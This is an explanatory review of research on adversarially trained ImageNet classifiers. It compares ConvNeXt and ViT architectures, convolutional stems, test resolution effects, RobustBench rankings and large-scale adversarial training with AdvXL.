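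As a further check, the group reversed the experiment on InternImage, a network whose filters can shift their sampling points to follow the shapes in an image. Replacing its original convolutional stem with a patch stem left ℓ∞ robustness at 47.0% and lowered ℓ2 robustness from 48.5% to 47.2% and ℓ1 robustness from 25.9% to 24.5%. The effect has the same direction as in the other results but is about a tenth as large as in ConvNeXt-T. This time the patch version received the additional clean training.

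### Why the stem might help

Singh and colleagues leave the cause open, but their tests of other stem designs rule out some simple explanations. All the networks below kept their downloaded clean weights outside the stem and had no clean training after the stem was changed.

| Network | Layers of the stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4, stride 4 (patch stem) | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
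| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7, stride 4 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7, stride 4; 3×3, stride 1 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7, stride 2; 3×3, stride 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5×5, stride 2; 3×3, stride 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | two 3×3, stride 2 (chosen) | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
| ViT-S | 16×16, stride 16 (patch stem) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| ViT-S | four 3×3, stride 2 (chosen) | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
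| ViT-S | four 3×3, stride 2, fewer channels | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| ViT-S | two 7×7, stride 4 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
| ViT-S | 7×7, stride 4; two 3×3, stride 2; one layer that keeps the grid | 40.4 | 46.4 | 32.6 |
| ViT-S | two 7×7, stride 4; two layers that keep the grid | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

Overlap between neighbouring windows, which a patch stem lacks, does not by itself explain the robustness gain from two 3×3 layers of stride 2. A single 7×7 layer of stride 4 gives each position the same window and the same overlap, but it raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 robustness by only 0.3 points. Spreading the downsampling over two layers is not enough either, since the version with a 7×7 layer first gained only 0.7 points.

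In ConvNeXt-T, smaller first filters are associated with better robustness to unseen attacks. The pattern does not hold in ViT-S, where all five convolutional stems performed about equally well in ℓ2 and those that began with 7×7 filters had the highest ℓ1 robustness. The group did not choose the 7×7 stems because they had lower ℓ∞ robustness than the four-layer stem, but someone mainly worried about ℓ1 attacks might choose one.

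Even the ranking of the ConvNeXt-T designs may come partly from the missing clean training. When the group gave the last two designs proper clean training before adversarial training, the difference between them became negligible in all three norms.

An earlier experiment from the same group seems to point the other way. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, gave a ResNet-50 a patch stem, and its ℓ2 robustness rose from 16.7% to 35.4% while ℓ∞ robustness stayed about the same (28.1% and 27.4%). They conjectured that a patch stem reduces the number of dimensions, working on separate groups of pixels, and that this brings the two threat models closer together. For a change $\delta$ to $d$ numbers,

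$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

With $d = 150{,}528$, the ℓ2 size of a change can be up to 388 times its ℓ∞ size. The two norms differ less when $d$ is smaller, so training against one should protect better against the other.

The later results fit this conjecture poorly. A ConvStem's windows overlap, yet it beats the patch stem in most of the small networks. A 4×4 colour patch also holds only 48 numbers, so a first layer with ResNet-50's usual 64 channels would output more numbers per patch than it takes in.

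The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. ResNet-50's original stem starts with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2, and in ConvNeXt-T, a stem that started the same way was hardly better than one that splits the image into patches. Overlapping convolutions may help only in certain forms, possibly not the one ResNet-50 uses.

Croce and Hein also found that changes outside the stem can shift ℓ2 robustness just as much, so the stem alone can't explain the differences. They turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step, training each version for 16 epochs and testing it on 1,000 images. One change to the shape of the blocks lowered ℓ2 robustness from 39.3% to 28.9%, and the next change, which removed some activations and normalisations, raised it to 37.0%. Adding Layer Scale, a set of learned multipliers on each block's output, lowered ℓ2 robustness from 36.7% to 29.5% but raised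 ℓ∞ robustness by 1.4 points.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) credit overlapping filters and more gradual shrinking of the image with improving robustness. They trained variants of ResNet-50 the same way and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack. With 4×4 filters, accuracy under attack rose steadily from 31.7% at stride 4, where the filters don't overlap, to 33.2% at stride 1. But they tested only ℓ∞ attacks, and a 1.5-point gain there does not explain ten-point gains in norms the network wasn't trained against.

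Large patches can even help against image changes that no attacker has optimised. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), convolutional networks with 16×16 patches outperformed the baselines on every robustness benchmark, by up to 6.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs have the textures of paintings. Larger patches could somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

### ConvNeXt or ViT

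Singh and colleagues found no clear winner between the two families. The table again gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

| Size, stem and length of training | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Small, patch stem, 300 epochs | 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 |
| Small, ConvStem, 300 epochs | 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 | 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |
| Large, patch stem, 50 epochs | 54.3 / 48.5 / 23.7 | 50.0 / 52.1 / 33.1 |
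| Large, ConvStem, 50 epochs | 54.4 / 50.1 / 24.8 | 52.6 / 54.4 / 31.2 |
| Large, ConvStem, 250 epochs | 56.1 / 49.1 / 23.3 | 54.7 / 56.3 / 32.1 |

ConvNeXt is more robust than ViT to ℓ∞ attacks in every row. In the unseen norms, the small networks with patch stems are nearly equal, so attention alone gave no extra protection there. ViT's advantage in those norms appears with the ConvStem and becomes large in the bigger networks. Longer training widened this advantage. Between 50 and 250 epochs, ViT-B with a ConvStem improved in all three norms, while ConvNeXt-B improved in ℓ∞ but lost about a point in each of the other two.

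In small networks, ViT's constant grid is at least as plausible an explanation for that advantage as attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the same constant grid but no attention, and with a ConvStem and 300 epochs of training it reached 49.2% in ℓ2 and 27.9% in ℓ1, the highest ℓ1 figure of any small network after that much training. Its weakness was ℓ∞, at 45.9%. Singh and colleagues did not train a large isotropic ConvNeXt, which would have tested this explanation where ViT's lead is greatest.

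For a defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem is the better choice. After 250 epochs, its robust accuracy against them is 1.5 points higher than that of ViT-B with a ConvStem. If the attacker might use another norm, the ViT-B has the advantage, with robust accuracy 7.2 points higher in ℓ2 and 8.7 points higher in ℓ1. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher, at 76.3% against 75.9%. Among small networks, the differences are about two points or less, and Singh and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt because it is much easier to train.

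These scores measure accuracy against each attack separately, not how many images survive all three. An attacker who can choose the norm for each image needs only one attack to succeed, so accuracy against such an attacker cannot exceed the lowest of the three scores, which is 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B and 32.1% for ViT-B. The true values could be much lower, because images that resist one attack may not resist another.

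"Unseen" is also a narrow term here, covering only two other norms at one radius each. Robustness to those may not carry over to other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested the adversarially trained ViT-S of Bai and colleagues and a ConvNeXt-T of their own against attacks that could repaint a 16×16-pixel square or a two-pixel frame around the image. The ViT was more robust to frames (25.8% to 18.7%), but the two were about level on squares (21.4% and 21.9%). In ℓ2 the ViT had led by almost ten points. The two networks were trained differently, so these gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of architecture.

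### Comparisons with more data and on other tasks

ConvNeXt's lead in ℓ∞ may hold only at the scale of ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and ViT models with the same method, which uses shrunken images for most of training. They measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack in ℓ∞, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Training images | ConvNeXt | ViT |
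|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B: 54.2% | ViT-B: 52.5% |
| ImageNet and 400 million web images | ConvNeXt-L: 58.5% | ViT-L: 62.2% |

ConvNeXt led by 1.7 points when trained on ImageNet alone, close to the margin that Singh and colleagues found. With larger networks and far more data, ViT led by 3.7 points. The experiment does not show whether size or data reversed the order, because both changed at once. ViT-L is also larger than ConvNeXt-L, with about 300 million parameters compared with 198 million, and Wang and colleagues chose their training settings using ViT-B.

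Later comparisons reach different conclusions, partly because they compare different things. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for training robust networks, concludes that adversarially trained ViTs do better than convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues had tested some of the toolkit's earlier models, and the only convolutional one was a ResNet-101, with 41.0% ℓ∞ robustness. The toolkit's ViT-B reached 43.0% with about twice as many parameters, but a lead over a ResNet is little evidence of how ViTs compare with ConvNeXt.

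*A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that, after 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, the best network on each of its six small datasets was convolutional. That ranking combines several tests, so a network can come first without being the most robust in any one norm. The result also depends on the loss, because convolutional networks did better with TRADES, which adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's prediction, than with the plain adversarial training that Singh and colleagues used. Attention-based networks did equally well with both.

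Differences in training and size still complicate such comparisons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust ImageNet networks. Its ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, but its ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, so the ResNet's lower robustness cannot be attributed to architecture alone. The ViT-B is also less than half the size of either the ConvNeXt-L or the Swin-L.

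## Testing the models and ranking them on RobustBench

Singh, Croce and Hein trained all their networks on images of 224×224 pixels, and the scores in the previous sections come from tests at that size. Most ImageNet photographs are larger, so testers must choose how far to shrink them. This choice can change robust accuracy by a percentage point or more, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on RobustBench.

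### Testing at higher resolution

Singh and colleagues tried test sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without retraining the networks. For a size of N pixels, they resized each photograph to N/0.875 and cut out the central N×N square, so the network always received the same part of the picture, in more or less detail. A larger image contains more 16×16 squares than a ViT has learned positions for, so the group interpolated the position information for these networks.

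Higher image resolution can raise clean accuracy by adding detail, but it also gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. A 256×256 image has 196,608 values, 31% more than a 224×224 image, and the attacker may change all of them. All eight networks were still most robust at a resolution of 256 or 288 pixels.

| Network | Best test size | Clean accuracy, 224 → best size | Robust accuracy, 224 → best size |
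|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 72.4 → 72.4 | 48.6 → 49.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 288 | 72.7 → 74.8 | 49.5 → 50.8 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 288 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 44.2 → 46.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 288 | 70.2 → 72.3 | 45.9 → 48.1 |
| ViT-S | 256 | 69.2 → 69.9 | 44.0 → 44.2 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 288 | 72.5 → 73.7 | 48.1 → 49.3 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 256 | 76.3 → 76.6 | 54.7 → 55.8 |
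| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 256 | 75.9 → 76.9 | 56.1 → 57.3 |

The benefit depends on the strength of the attack. For ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem, the group measured accuracy at several ℓ∞ radii:

| Radius | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
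| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At every image size from 224 to 320 pixels, 73% to 75% of the images that this network classifies correctly remain correct under attack at 4/255, so its robust accuracy rises mainly because its clean accuracy does. At 8/255, that share falls from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320, and by 288 pixels this decline outweighs the gain in clean accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the results for every network, because ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem gained 0.8 points of robust accuracy without any gain in clean accuracy.

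The 57.3% is a real improvement for anyone who uses the network, but reaching it takes about a third more computation per image. Comparing it with other groups' scores at 224 pixels would be unfair, since their networks might gain from larger images too.

### Why ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores need a matching radius

With a fixed ℓ2 radius, the attack gets weaker as the image grows. An attacker who spreads a change of length $\epsilon$ evenly over $d$ values can move each of them by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. At radius 2, that is 0.0052 for a 224-pixel image and 0.0036 for a 320-pixel one. To keep the budget per value constant, the radius has to grow with the side length $N$ of the image:

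$$\epsilon_2(N) = 2 \times \frac{N}{224}$$

For 320 pixels, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 2.86. The ℓ1 radius would have to grow in proportion to the number of values, from 75 to about 153. This convention also has a drawback, because a larger radius lets the attacker change individual pixels more.

When Singh and colleagues scaled the ℓ2 radius in this way, the gains from higher resolution were marginal. Networks with a ConvStem kept nearly the same robust accuracy even on much larger images.

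That result matters for the figures Wang and colleagues published for ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem, a 198-million-parameter network that Singh and colleagues released but did not include in their paper's tables.

| Test size | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |

Most of the apparent gain from higher resolution in ℓ2 (9.2 points) and ℓ1 (11.6 points) probably comes from weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues state the same radii for both rows, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1, so the attacker at 320 pixels had only 70% of the ℓ2 budget per value and 49% of the ℓ1 budget. The 1.7-point gain in ℓ∞ does not have this problem.

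### The entries on RobustBench

In May 2026, the RobustBench list that Croce and colleagues maintain ranked 29 robust ImageNet networks by their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. Six of them come from the 2023 study by Singh, Croce and Hein.

The main rivals to Singh, Croce and Hein's models are the ConvNeXt and Swin networks that Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues adversarially trained for 300 epochs in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Three later methods also rank high. MIMIR first trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images, then trains it adversarially. MeanSparse modifies the internal features of an already robust network, and MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one.

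| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Chang Liu and colleagues, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | Chang Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 6 | MeanSparse, ConvNeXt-L | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| **7** | **Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem** | **77.00%** | **57.70%** |
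| 8 | Chang Liu and colleagues, Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| **9** | **Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem** | **75.90%** | **56.14%** |
| 10 | MIMIR, Swin-B | 76.62% | 55.90% |
| 11 | Chang Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 76.02% | 55.82% |
| **12** | **Singh and colleagues, ViT-B + ConvStem** | **76.30%** | **54.66%** |
| **14** | **Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem** | **74.10%** | **52.42%** |
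| **16** | **Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem** | **72.72%** | **49.46%** |
| **18** | **Singh and colleagues, ViT-S + ConvStem** | **72.56%** | **48.08%** |

The ranking seems to have changed little since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no RobustBench model newer than that year. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as 31 March 2025.

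Singh and colleagues described their results as state of the art. This was narrowly true for networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Their best ConvNeXt-B, which they trained with three attack steps and which is not on the list, reached 56.28% robust accuracy, compared with 56.16% for Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-B. Among larger networks, Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were both more robust than any of Singh and colleagues' models.

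The two ConvNeXt-L models are closer than their ranks suggest. The rival version scored 0.8 points higher than the Tübingen version, but its adversarial training took roughly three times as much computation. Wang and colleagues count about 100 epochs for the Tübingen version and 300 for the rival. Their count leaves out the clean training that produced the Tübingen network's initial weights.

Increasing ConvNeXt's size also did not improve its robustness to attacks in norms that were not used in training. At 224 pixels, ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem has 47.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 22.2% under ℓ1 attacks, slightly less than ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, which has a seventh as many parameters. The RobustBench list does not reflect this because it ranks ImageNet networks only by ℓ∞ scores.

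### How to read small gaps

The models are tested on 5,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-B is therefore ahead of ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem by one image, and MIMIR leads the list by six images.

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, but all networks face the same images, so the error of a difference depends on how often two networks disagree. If one network alone withstands the attack on $b$ images and the other alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is roughly

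$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{5000}$$

If two networks disagreed on 500 images, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, so even a half-point lead would be unconvincing. The list gives only totals, which are not enough to work out $b$ and $c$. The calculation also ignores random variation between training runs.

Close rankings can change when networks are tested on a different sample of images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* scored many of the same networks on 1,000 other validation images. Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-L scored higher than MIMIR's, 62.3% to 61.4%, and the Tübingen ConvNeXt-L scored higher than Chang Liu and colleagues', 60.5% to 60.1%. Both results reverse the order on RobustBench. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this smaller sample can't establish which network in either pair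 is more robust. The six Tübingen networks, most of which have scores further apart, kept their order.

Better attacks can also change the ranking. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 62.12% for MeanSparse's Swin-L, which would put it first by a wide margin, but the May 2026 list shows 58.92%. RobustBench invites attacks designed for a particular model, and one of these probably explains the lower figure. On the current numbers, both MeanSparse networks are slightly less robust than the networks from Chang Liu and colleagues that they modify.

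Croce and Hein, two of the three people behind the Tübingen networks, also helped to create AutoAttack and RobustBench. The networks' training relies on APGD, as AutoAttack does. However, the code, rules and choice of test images are public, and anyone can submit a model or a stronger attack. The ranking also does not depend much on AutoAttack. In the test on 1,000 other images, a 100-step PGD attack put 17 RobustBench networks in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

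### Scaling up to a billion images

The highest published score, 71.0% under AutoAttack, is far above the top score on the RobustBench list. Wang and colleagues reached it with their largest network, a ViT with about one billion parameters. They trained it with AdvXL, a method that reduces the computation needed for adversarial training enough to make it practical on a collection of about 1.3 billion web images.

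AdvXL saves computation by starting with small images and weak attacks. The largest network first trained on 5.12 billion samples, counting repeats, at 84×84 pixels with two attack steps per image, then on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels with three steps, and finally on 6.4 million at 336 pixels. In a trial with ViT-B on ImageNet, training mostly on 112-pixel images saved three quarters of the computation and lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 2.0 points. Without the short stage at full size, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 39.3%.

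Web images come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore used the text encoder of a CLIP model, a type of network that learns to match pictures with descriptions. The encoder turns each caption into a vector $t_i$, and the network in training turns the attacked image into a vector $v_i$. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

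The loss is low when each image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch, and each caption matches its own image best. The network also learns the number $\tau$, which controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. Adversarial training then uses this loss as usual, with the text encoder fixed.

Smaller experiments suggest that a larger network needs more data to be useful. The table gives accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack.

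| Network | Training images | Samples in the first stage | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

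Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21k and longer training. More varied images helped ViT-L even when the amount of training stayed the same. The last row differs in both the data and the length of training, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The billion-parameter network took about 12 times as much computation as Chang Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. Its 71.0% shows what adversarial training can reach with far more resources, but is little help in judging the Tübingen recipe for ImageNet alone.

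Wang and colleagues' network scored 70.4% against unseen ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against unseen ℓ1 attacks. They report leads of 14.2 and 12.9 points over the previous best, using the scores of ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem at 320 pixels. If they tested their own network at 336 pixels, the size used in its last training stage, both networks faced similarly weak attacks. The leads would then be roughly fair, but the scores would not be comparable with results at 224 pixels.

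AdvXL is missing from the RobustBench model list, but this is not evidence that its networks failed a test. Networks usually join the list when their developers submit them, and Croce and colleagues note that the full leaderboard has a few more entries, including some that their developers wanted to keep off the list. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to exceed 71.0%, but the list has no models from those years, so it would not show one.

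### What the ranking leaves out

RobustBench shows a network's clean accuracy but not how much adversarial training reduced it. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives clean accuracy after both ordinary and adversarial training for their seven ConvStem designs. On average, these networks classified 81.0% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 73.4% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.6 points.

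Bunzel made a similar comparison for 30 robust ImageNet networks, using published accuracies of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related design. The robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average, with results ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. The average includes old ResNets, so it is a poor guide to the best current models. The ten most robust networks averaged 77.9% clean accuracy, 4.6 points below the median ordinary network trained without extra data and 13.1 below the best.

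MixedNUTS comes closest to ordinary accuracy, at 81.48%, about one point below that median. Compared with the robust Swin-L it builds on, it gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy, but it has to run two large networks for every image.

Robust networks also don't necessarily classify images as people do. The researchers behind the test on 1,000 other images studied this with 1,008 artificial pictures on which robust networks disagreed. For each picture, they chose two networks $f$ and $g$ and two classes $A$ and $B$, such as lion and race car. An automatic search then adjusted the input of an image generator to minimise

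$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

so that one network confidently classified the picture $x$ as $A$ and the other as $B$. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two classes.

The four networks that the researchers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, so confusing pictures don't explain the difference.

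The researchers then tested 17 more RobustBench networks, including all six from Tübingen. None of these had been used to make the pictures, and they agreed with people more often, between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. The average was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

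These pictures differ from real photographs by far more than the small changes that adversarial training protects against, so the disagreement doesn't contradict the networks' robustness scores. The study also included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network's judgements more or less like people's.
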